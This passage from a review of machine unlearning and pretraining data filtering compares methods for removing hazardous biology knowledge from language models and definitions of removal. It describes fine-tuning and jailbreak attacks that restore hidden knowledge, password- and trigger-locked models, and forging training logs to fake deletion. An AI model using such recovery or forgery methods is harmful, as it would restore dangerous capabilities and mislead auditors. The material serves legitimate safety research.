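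The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the annealing phase, where it discarded 4.96% of the documents.

While measuring the effect, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, far more than guessing does. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice questions, these models scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method applied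 after pretraining that scrambles a model's representations of harmful text. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

### How much training brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about hazardous biology. According to their review of earlier work, a few hundred steps or fewer are enough to undo existing methods applied after pretraining. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens.

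This fine-tuning teaches the hazardous facts directly, so it measures how fast a model learns them, whether or not it knew them before. A second experiment distinguished recovering old knowledge from learning new facts by fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which can teach a model little about bioweapons. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge, while the filtered models had none to recover.

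Ten thousand training steps are inexpensive in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of this length costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be harder than paying for the run. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

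Filtering gives little protection when the omitted data are readily available. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

The amount of training needed also depends heavily on what researchers count as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Part of this improvement probably came from learning the style of research articles, which takes less training than learning medicine.

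Glarou and Jaggi also made the model harder to teach by running one step of gradient ascent on some of the discarded medical documents once every 50 steps of pretraining. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the same point, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but it also became somewhat worse at biology. A model that never learned something can therefore still be made more resistant to learning it, and a developer may want more than removal. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding false statements about hazardous biology to the annealing phase, but found no convincing benefit.

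### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard each page whole, though an article about growing vegetables may mention salmonella in a single sentence. Short passages can matter. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that quoted the occasional French phrase. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall this example and propose filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, with biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. Their method has three steps:

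1. Label a sample of text. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks another model's representations down into features people can often interpret, supplied 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Its neighbours needed only a weak response to one, so that the labels would cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
2. Train a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text in both directions, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing depending on the words around it.
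3. Run the classifier over the training data and pretrain the model. With *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Both filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

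Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model. Loss masking needed 3 times as many, but document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering, though they tested answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford tested the prediction of text.

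Even after token filtering, a linear probe could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model. A model can evidently recognise a topic it knows very little about, so a probe that detects the topic is poor evidence that the model has the knowledge. This recognition is useful for safety training. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused twice as many as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

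Filtering seems to work less well for attitudes than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to lead into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model needs no precise information to be rude or compliant, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold, which catches more of the targeted text but also discards more harmless text, made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, though it lowered general performance.

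### Collecting knowledge in weights that can be deleted

*Gradient routing* keeps the unwanted text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it. For each example, ordinary training calculates how a change in every weight would affect the error. This set of numbers is the *gradient*, and training uses it to adjust all the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of the adjustments, depending on what the example is about. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used it in three steps:

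1. Expand the network by adding extra neurons to some layers.
2. Route the learning. On selected tokens in the unwanted text, the original neurons in those layers learn little or nothing, so the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate, or delete, the extra neurons, and train briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

Researchers tested this on children's stories, treating those that mention trees or forests as the unwanted material. They then retrained each model on 64 of the unwanted stories. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering withstood the retraining best. Routing did only about as well as RMU once the researchers allowed for its general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering, though it also made the model worse at the other stories.

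Cloud and colleagues call their explanation *absorption*. Training on the labelled examples makes the extra neurons good at predicting examples on the unwanted topic. These neurons are also active when the network sees an unlabelled example on the same topic, so the network already predicts it fairly well, and the remaining neurons have little error left to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one number in a model's representation, but that number came to represent "Oregon" and "Sacramento" too.

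*Selective gradient masking*, from *Beyond Data Filtering*, is a stricter version. It reserves a small part of every layer, such as 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, and treats three groups of text differently:

- text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights;
- text labelled as safe passes through with the reserved part switched off, so the network learns to work without it;
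- all other text trains the whole network normally.

Developers set the reserved weights to zero at the end of training. To measure how much knowledge leaks into the other weights, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

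The relearning test used a larger model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. The compute penalty in the table shows how much less training an unfiltered model would have needed to predict the same text equally well.

| Method | Steps to regain biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biology articles | 325 | 7% | −10% |
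| Filter for biology and the three neighbouring subjects | 350 | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than an unfiltered one on general topics because the freed compute was used to train them on more articles about those topics. Masking preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did, but the narrow filter was nearly as robust as the other two methods and lost much less of that knowledge.

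Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own removable module. A company could train one model, then switch the virology module on for vetted researchers and off for everyone else. When all the data was labelled, the results were close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters. When only half was labelled, the model with the modules removed predicted text on the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. The researchers' retraining tests used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped adversary to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

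*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the technique to models with up to 32 billion parameters. It adds the removable parts to a pretrained network, so they can hold only what the model learns after pretraining.

### Knowledge that reaches the model anyway

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about hazardous biology from the abstracts of research papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, since this takes only reading skill and some general biology. A model that had never been exposed to any of the hazardous material could do the same, so even complete removal gives no protection when the prompt supplies the information.

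Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

A model that can search the web can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person could run the same search. That is true of a single fact in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring if the model can also find, combine and explain dozens of papers that the person could not follow.

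Filtering may add less protection when a model can search the web and runs on the company's own servers. The company already has to prevent the model from misusing what it finds online, and safeguards that manage this should also work for what the model remembers. Filtering matters more for open-weight models, because users can switch such safeguards off. It may also make the safeguards more effective. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason about the topic at length, which would give a monitor much more text in which to notice misuse.

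A capable model might also reassemble dangerous knowledge from harmless material, as Barez, Fu and colleagues expect. Cloud and colleagues add that a filter broad enough to prevent this in biology could leave the model useless for the subject. Rathi and Radford worry that stronger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. So far, filtering has worked better at larger sizes. In their experiments and in those of Roland and colleagues, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones. However, these models had at most 5 billion parameters, and the trend is in how well they predict text, which is weak evidence about whether a much stronger model could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning.

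### What developers have disclosed

Several leading developers say they filter hazardous material but give few details. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. In the statements that O'Brien and colleagues looked at, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not specify what they had filtered, how much of it there was, or how they had checked the result.

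In an Anthropic experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, so the experiment does not show how filtering would affect a model with strong knowledge of them. Chen and colleagues left relearning to future work.

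They also found that a classifier's test score poorly predicts how well it works as a filter. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second step, and the WMDP score rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and that the makers of ESM3-open, another biological model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

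The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

### What filtering costs

Filtering needs little compute, but it discards a lot of useful text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the filter used by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Their models did not score noticeably worse on standard tests, perhaps because these tests do not cover the specialised biology next to the hazardous topics. In Anthropic's experiment, performance dropped first in harmless chemistry and biology when the filter became too aggressive.

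Better classifiers would solve only part of this problem. Classifiers detect text about a dangerous subject, but the aim is to remove text that makes a model more capable in it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities.

A company also has to decide what to leave out before pretraining, the most expensive stage of development. If it recognises a danger only afterwards, it must train again or use a substitute such as distillation from an unlearned model. Gradient routing has the same drawback. Restoring filtered material is easier, as Rathi and Radford found that a developer could do it fairly efficiently with further training. A company could therefore offer the filtered model to the public and a fuller version to researchers it trusts.

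## Definitions of removal and what each would certify

A claim that a method removes knowledge may mean only that the model fails a quiz, or it may mean that nobody could tell the model's weights from those of a retrained model. The table lists six definitions of removal, roughly from weakest to strongest. M is the edited model, and R is a model that was never exposed to the knowledge.

| Definition | Formula | What it certifies | What it does not cover |
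|---|---|---|---|
| Silence under ordinary questions | accuracy of M on fixed questions = chance | Ordinary users will rarely see the material | Unusual prompts |
| Silence under any prompt | highest accuracy of M under any prompt = chance | Nobody can get the material by prompting | Further training |
| Unreadable representations | lowest loss of any probe in a class = loss of the best constant guess | Probes of this class cannot read the property | Other probes, and knowledge that stays in the weights |
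| No head start in relearning | training that M needs ≥ training that R needs | M is no better a starting point than R | Cases with no R to compare |
| Zero information | I(U(θ); Y) = 0 | The edited weights give no clue to the answer | Skills, and facts that one can work out |
| Indistinguishable from retraining | e^−ε ≤ P(M in S) / P(R in S) ≤ e^ε, for every set S of possible models | Nobody can tell whether training included a given record | The same knowledge in other records |

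### Silence, probes and relearning

A fixed set of ordinary questions measures accidental leaks. Low accuracy on it can come from planted errors, which *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) describes as adding knowledge instead of removing it. The paper's method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about a person. The trained models refused more than 90% of the time and were about as uncertain as a random guesser. An even spread is better than a planted error because it does not point away from the right answer. But it describes only the model's outputs, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual student matched the outputs of a model never exposed to Korean, yet could still learn Korean faster than that model.

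Removal can also be defined as the model not revealing the knowledge under any prompt. This standard depends on the worst case over all possible prompts, rather than the average over a fixed test. Nobody can compute that worst case, so failing to find a prompt that reveals the knowledge never confirms that none exists.

Guardedness means that no probe of a given class can predict the target information from a model's representations better than a constant guess. If this held for every prompt and the class included the model's own last step, the model's outputs would not reveal the information. In practice, researchers check guardedness on particular inputs, which doesn't show whether weights unused by those inputs still store the information.

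Comparing how much training models need to relearn information also tests their weights, because training can bring out whatever the weights hold. The comparison should use the most efficient known training method for each model. Even then, relearning speed doesn't establish whether the information is missing. Deeb and Roger point out that a method can do well on such a test just by making the model hard to train. RepNoise did something like this, and the model still held the facts. Researchers have also constructed a model that recovers in one step although its training excluded the data.

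### Zero information about the answer

Deeb and Roger define removal without reference to any particular attack. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the right answer, Y. In each world, a developer trains a model on text that gives the year and then applies the unlearning method U to its weights θ. Training is partly random, so each world could produce many different sets of weights. The method has removed the year if every set is equally likely in both worlds:

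I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The weights may then vary by chance, but not because of the answer, so no analysis of them can reveal the year.

If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit of information. If someone can work out the right year from the weights 90% of the time, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights must contain at least 0.53 bits about the answer. A model that always names the wrong year still contains the full bit, because the right year is always the other one.

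Developers cannot train a large model many times in two worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate the information with attacks like their retraining test, which uses the facts in T to recover those in V. The best unlearning method is the one that minimises

highest average accuracy on V that any attack achieves, given T and the unlearned weights

High accuracy after retraining proves that the weights hold information about V. Accuracy near chance makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because other attacks might recover the information.

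The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess. A model with general knowledge of history can already rule out that the WHO was founded a million years ago, and no unlearning method should remove that knowledge. If a model can work out the answer from the retained data, its weights will depend on the answer even after perfect unlearning.

Skills fit the definition even less well. 7 × 8 could not have been 57, so there is no second set of weights to compare. A researcher could compare models that had and had not practised multiplication, but this returns to using the never-exposed model as the standard. The attack also fails as a test, because practice on some products teaches a model to work out others. Deeb and Roger cite WMDP's skill-based questions as one reason the original benchmark did not suit their test.

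### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Privacy researchers start from a record that someone wants deleted. *Exact unlearning* means retraining the model without that record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes reducing the computation by dividing the data into separate parts, training one network on each and combining their predictions. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one network, though even this may take too much computation.

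*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing weights to resemble those that retraining without the deleted data would give. One method logs the weight changes that each example caused and later subtracts them. This doesn't remove the example's effect on later updates, which were computed from weights it had helped to set.

Bringing a model's weights close to those of a retrained model does not guarantee removal. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple linear model in which each training example controls one weight, which is zero if the example was absent. If approximate unlearning shrinks that weight from 5 to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not zero still knows the example was there.

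Guo and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. Their standard, *certified removal*, holds if for every dataset, every record and every set S of possible models

e^−ε ≤ P(edited model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε

Retraining achieves ε = 0. With ε = 0.1, an outcome can be at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other. A looser version allows the bound to fail with a small probability δ.

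This standard also limits what anyone can learn from the weights about the WHO's founding year. Suppose the guarantee covers the removal of every record that gives the year, and the remaining data contain no clue to it. Retraining would then produce the same distribution of models in two worlds that differ only in that year. In each world, the probability of getting any particular weights by editing is within a factor of e^ε of the probability of getting them by retraining, so those weights are at most e^(2ε) times as likely in one world as in the other. For ε = 0.1 this factor is 1.22, so the best possible guess between two equally likely years is right at most 55% of the time. At ε = 0, the weights hold no information about the year.

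Even ε = 0 does not guarantee that a model will stop giving the information it was meant to forget. A model retrained without the removed data may still answer correctly from general knowledge or from other records, as the image model did after seeing Mickey Mouse in personal photographs. The strongest definition in the table therefore does not imply the weakest.

For linear models, Guo and colleagues achieve certified removal with a single update:

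new weights = w + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, and H describes how the error on the remaining data curves around the current weights w. The updated weights are close to the retrained weights, but the small difference between them could still reveal something about the example. To mask this difference, the developer adds a random term to the training objective before training begins. Ordinary least-squares regression needs no masking because the update is exact. When the update is not exact, the differences add up over successive deletions.

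The proof holds only for a *convex* training objective, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and deep networks do not have one. The size of H is another obstacle, because it has a row and a column for every weight and would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) extends (ε, δ) guarantees to networks without convex objectives by adding noise during fine-tuning and limiting the size of the gradients or the weights.

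Certified removal is related to *differential privacy*, a property of training algorithms whose results barely depend on any single record. If a developer trains a model this way, deleting a record requires no change to the model. Guo and colleagues note that most such models are considerably less accurate than models trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy is also a stricter condition than certified removal. A classifier that stores its examples and compares new cases with them is not differentially private, but its owner can completely remove an example by deleting it from the store.

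### Whether the weights can prove deletion

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can use a model's finished weights to prove that data was deleted, because training on different data can produce the same weights. Each training step uses only the average gradient of a small batch of examples. If gradients were single numbers, a batch with gradients of 2 and 4 would have the same effect as a batch with 1 and 5, since both average 3.

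A company could exploit this without changing its model. It would replace every batch in its training log that contained the deleted record with another that has nearly the same average gradient, then present the *forged* log as proof of retraining. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. A company can at most show an auditor that it carried out a suitable procedure correctly.

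Later work suggests that auditors could catch existing forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) considers a verifier who recomputes the steps in the log. Even an honest log produces small mismatches because different hardware rounds and adds numbers differently. The mismatches from forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger. With the original hardware and software, the verifier could require an exact match, and the paper cites a proof that existing attacks cannot produce one.

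Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for several classes of models, the set of data points that could imitate a given gradient shrinks towards nothing as the permitted error gets smaller. Forging is therefore difficult, because a forger would need very unusual data, which statistical tests might detect. Suliman and colleagues are more cautious about future attacks. They accept that infinitely many batches may share a gradient, and only conjecture that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible.

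These replies make a training log more credible, but they do not help an auditor who has only the weights, so Thudi and colleagues' main point still holds. They recommend verifiable computation, in which a company proves that it ran a stated procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs, which can let the company prove its claim without disclosing the underlying data. It also adds defences against two kinds of forgery.

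The objection does not defeat certified removal or zero information, because both are defined by probabilities over many possible training runs. Both describe procedures, so inspecting one finished model cannot show whether either holds. Under either definition, a company may leave a model unchanged after a deletion request only if the training procedure was about as likely to produce the same weights without the record. Showing that other data could have produced those weights is not enough.

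### Counting the bits of further training

Relearning tests usually count training steps or examples, but examples differ in how much they teach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) counts bits instead, to distinguish *eliciting* an ability that a model already has from *teaching* it a new one.

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer that the model expects takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The total number of bits sent is the description length, MDL. *Excess description length* (EDL) subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost with the final model:

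EDL = MDL − n × L_test

Here n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the final model's average error on new examples, in bits. The difference estimates how much generally useful information the model learned.

For example, on 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses needs 2 bits per answer, and a trained one needs 0.1. If a model already has the ability and reaches 0.1 bits per answer after three answers, the description length is 3 × 2 + 97 × 0.1 = 15.7 bits. Subtracting the trained model's 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits leaves an EDL of 5.7 bits. If another model reaches 0.1 only after 60 answers, its EDL is 114 bits.

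According to *Bits That Count*, eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example is enough. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a relevant skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information needed later by a factor of about 10 to 100, which is good evidence that the measure responds to prior knowledge. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

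Excess description length (EDL), which is measured in bits, could give the relearning definition a common unit. An edited model would pass if it needed at least as many bits as a never-exposed model to reach the same performance. Unlike the zero-information definition, this one works for skills. But EDL depends on the training algorithm, so both models must be trained with the same one. Learning the format of the answers can also look like learning the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answers themselves.

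A model can have a small EDL without hiding any knowledge. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL averages zero when the training answers are random and carry no information about the test answers. It would also average zero for a model that had never seen a set of unguessable dates, trained on some of them and was tested on the rest, because the model would have nothing general to learn. A model with suppressed dates might also absorb few bits, but its accuracy on the test dates would rise. The number of bits is therefore informative only when considered with the resulting improvement in accuracy.

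### A dispute over "erased" models

Researchers currently disagree about whether RMU removes knowledge because they define removal differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) classifies models unlearned with RMU and NPO as erased, but Deeb and Roger found that retraining restored most of what RMU had hidden.

Dingeto adapted a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for signs of recognition. The adapted test reads a model's representation at the end of each answer option. It computes the average difference between the representations of right and wrong options on questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. On a new question, it picks the option whose representation lies furthest in that direction. The table gives results for versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.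 Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Right option identified | Same test on questions the model never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Answers properly only with a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| RMU (85% before unlearning) | 39% | 35% |

Dingeto calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay fixed, and erased if none can. This definition does not rule out relearning, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the "erased" knowledge. Deeb and Roger want to know whether the weights still hold the information, so they allow the weights to be trained. Knowledge can count as erased under Dingeto's definition and still be present under Deeb and Roger's, since a model may store a fact that no prompt can reach.

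The disagreement is also factual. The handwritten jailbreaks that Deeb and Roger cite worked on RMU models, so those models would not count as erased even by Dingeto's own criterion. Dingeto's Gemma model may be more resistant, but its low recognition score cannot show this, because probes failed on RMU models that jailbreaks still worked on.

The paper goes too far when it treats a low score as evidence that knowledge is "gone". The score better supports the narrower claim that RMU disrupts the model's representations and does more than block an answer at the output. Dingeto acknowledges that developers could train a model to defeat the test, and that the clearest result comes from a single RMU run.

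### Which definition fits which use

If a company runs a model on its own computers and users can only send prompts, the relevant standard is that no prompt can make the model reveal the targeted knowledge. Suppression is enough in this case if the harm arises only when text reaches a user, and the company can keep the weights secure and correct failures as it finds them. The suppression need not be perfect, because the company can also monitor requests and block accounts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes suppression as adequate against casual attempts to extract information, but not against someone who searches systematically for prompts. A company that lets customers fine-tune the model also needs to consider how much fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

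Surveys disagree about what unlearning hazardous knowledge requires. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* requires equivalence to a retrained model, both for hazardous knowledge and for backdoors, and finds that none of the methods it reviewed achieves this. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about access, because the stricter survey includes attackers who have the model's weights. Ren and colleagues' position is reasonable for a well-guarded model on a company's servers, but not for one that anyone can download.

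Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so it offers little assurance that the model doesn't produce the knowledge or that probes fail to find it. The most useful standard is how much effort it takes to relearn the knowledge. For separate facts, a stricter standard is that the model retains no information about them. Suppression may still be acceptable if undoing it would be harder than getting the same knowledge elsewhere, such as from a textbook or another open model. But the developer has to estimate the easiest possible way to recover the knowledge, including methods nobody has tried yet. Where a mistake could contribute to mass casualties, that uncertainty is a strong reason to insist on removal.

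A legal duty to erase concerns particular records. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure when, for example, they withdraw consent or a company processed their data unlawfully. Exact or certified unlearning with an auditable log fits such a request best, because it addresses whether the record still influences the model. A weaker guarantee may be legally sufficient, since the EDPB counts a model as anonymous if extracting personal data from it is unlikely enough. Guo and colleagues also say that weaker guarantees than theirs may satisfy the person who asked for deletion. Hiding the data from users would probably not be enough.

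Whether suppression is enough for copyright is less clear. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* considers it sufficient because it treats reproduction of copyrighted text as the harm. The German ruling in *GEMA v. OpenAI* implies that a developer would have to remove a memorised copy from the weights even if no user could see it.

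## Why tests of outputs count suppression as success

Most unlearning papers check only the weakest of these definitions, that the model does not reveal the knowledge when asked a fixed set of questions. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models. In 82% of them, researchers judged success by questions on a forget set, where scores should fall, and a retain set, where scores should stay steady. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that hides knowledge from one that lacks it, and it often gives a better score to the model that hides it.

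### How a low score comes to favour hiding

The argument has five steps:

1. An output-level test records a model's replies to a finite list of prompts and nothing else.
2. Many different sets of weights produce the same replies.
3. Unlearning starts from weights that hold the knowledge and stops when the score is low enough, so it tends to end at a nearby set of weights that passes the test.
4. The retain set penalises changes to weights that other knowledge also uses. Hiding an answer can leave those weights alone, but removing the knowledge often cannot.
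5. Suppression therefore gets the same forget score as removal at less cost to general ability, so it ranks as high or higher.

A full set of answers to WMDP's 1,273 four-option biology questions takes 2,546 bits to record, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take 128 billion. There are far more possible models than possible sets of answers, so huge numbers of different models must give identical answers.

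That training stays close to its starting point is only a tendency, though Sadhu and colleagues estimate how strong it is. Suppose the error on the retain set may rise by at most ε, and training spreads its changes evenly over n weights. Near a well-trained model, the error grows with the square of the change, which gives

typical change per weight ≤ √(2ε / (n × F))

where F measures how sensitive the retain error is to an average weight. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, ε = 0.02 and F of about 1, the limit is 2.2 millionths. A method can go further if it changes fewer weights, or weights that the retained text hardly uses. Nor does the retain set always protect hidden knowledge. In Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder, training on the other features did most of the erasing.

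The training objective can also lead a model to keep recognising what it should forget. Ren and colleagues point out that gradient ascent trains a model to make errors whenever the forgotten text is in the prompt. They describe an experiment that used questions about invented authors, with the forgotten, retained and never-seen questions all drawn from the same source. After unlearning, the model's representations of the retained and never-seen questions were still similar, but those of the forgotten questions had moved far away. A model that had lost the material would represent the forgotten questions much like the never-seen ones.

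The scorecard below is invented, to illustrate the problem. Model A hides a set of facts, and model B never saw them.

| Output measure (invented figures) | Model A, hiding | Model B, never exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on the facts | 25% | 25% |
| The same questions, paraphrased | 25% | 25% |
| Word overlap with the correct answers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Questions on retained facts | 80% | 80% |
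| General exam | 60% | 60% |

Retraining both models on some of the facts and testing them on the rest could tell them apart, but no row records the result of such a test. If a developer really removed the facts from a third model and it lost three points on the general exam as a result, that model would rank last. The closest real case is the pair of student models that matched a teacher with no Korean and then learned Korean at different speeds.

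### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each invented author, and researchers try to make a model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Its main measure uses the *truth ratio*, which compares the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's truth ratios have the same distribution as those of a never-exposed model. This output test is demanding enough that a model that refused everything would fail it. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers use TOFU without the never-exposed model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

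MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter novels, has six criteria. Three concern forgetting: whether the model continues passages word for word, whether it answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can infer from its probabilities that they were in its training data (*membership inference*). The others concern general ability, large forget sets and repeated requests. MUSE supplies a never-exposed model, but only the membership test directly compares unlearned models with it. The other two forgetting measures count less overlap with the original as better. By that rule, all four unlearned models in Zhang and colleagues' Harry Potter test beat the never-exposed one.

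WMDP has no never-exposed model at all, and lower accuracy on its hazardous questions counts as success.

### What happened when researchers tested the benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues got almost perfect results on TOFU without changing the model's weights. Their filter searched each question and answer for the full name of any author to be forgotten and replaced the answer with an apology if it found one. It blocked between 99.7% and 100% of the forget questions, and every retain question got its correct answer. The one forget question it missed contained only the author's surname. The filter passes only the simpler version of the test, which doesn't include a comparison with a model that was never exposed to the data.

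The researchers then made small changes to the questions. In one experiment, they asked about two authors at once, one forgotten and one retained. A model that had never been trained on the forgotten author made up an answer about that author and answered correctly about the other. A model trained to prefer refusals refused to answer either question. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, let both through in the same example. Models trained with gradient ascent did better on paired questions, although their answers about retained authors were worse to begin with.

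In the WMDP experiment, one wrong option in each harmless exam question was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2". The original model generally did slightly better, perhaps because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's score fell by about 28 percentage points, to nearly the level of guessing. Its near-normal score on the unmodified exam had not shown how easily a single word could trigger the effects of unlearning.

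A score can also depend on an incidental detail of the test's format. The software that runs WMDP puts a line naming the subject before each question, and the names of the harmless subjects often included the word "college". ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that word. Without the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between two classes.

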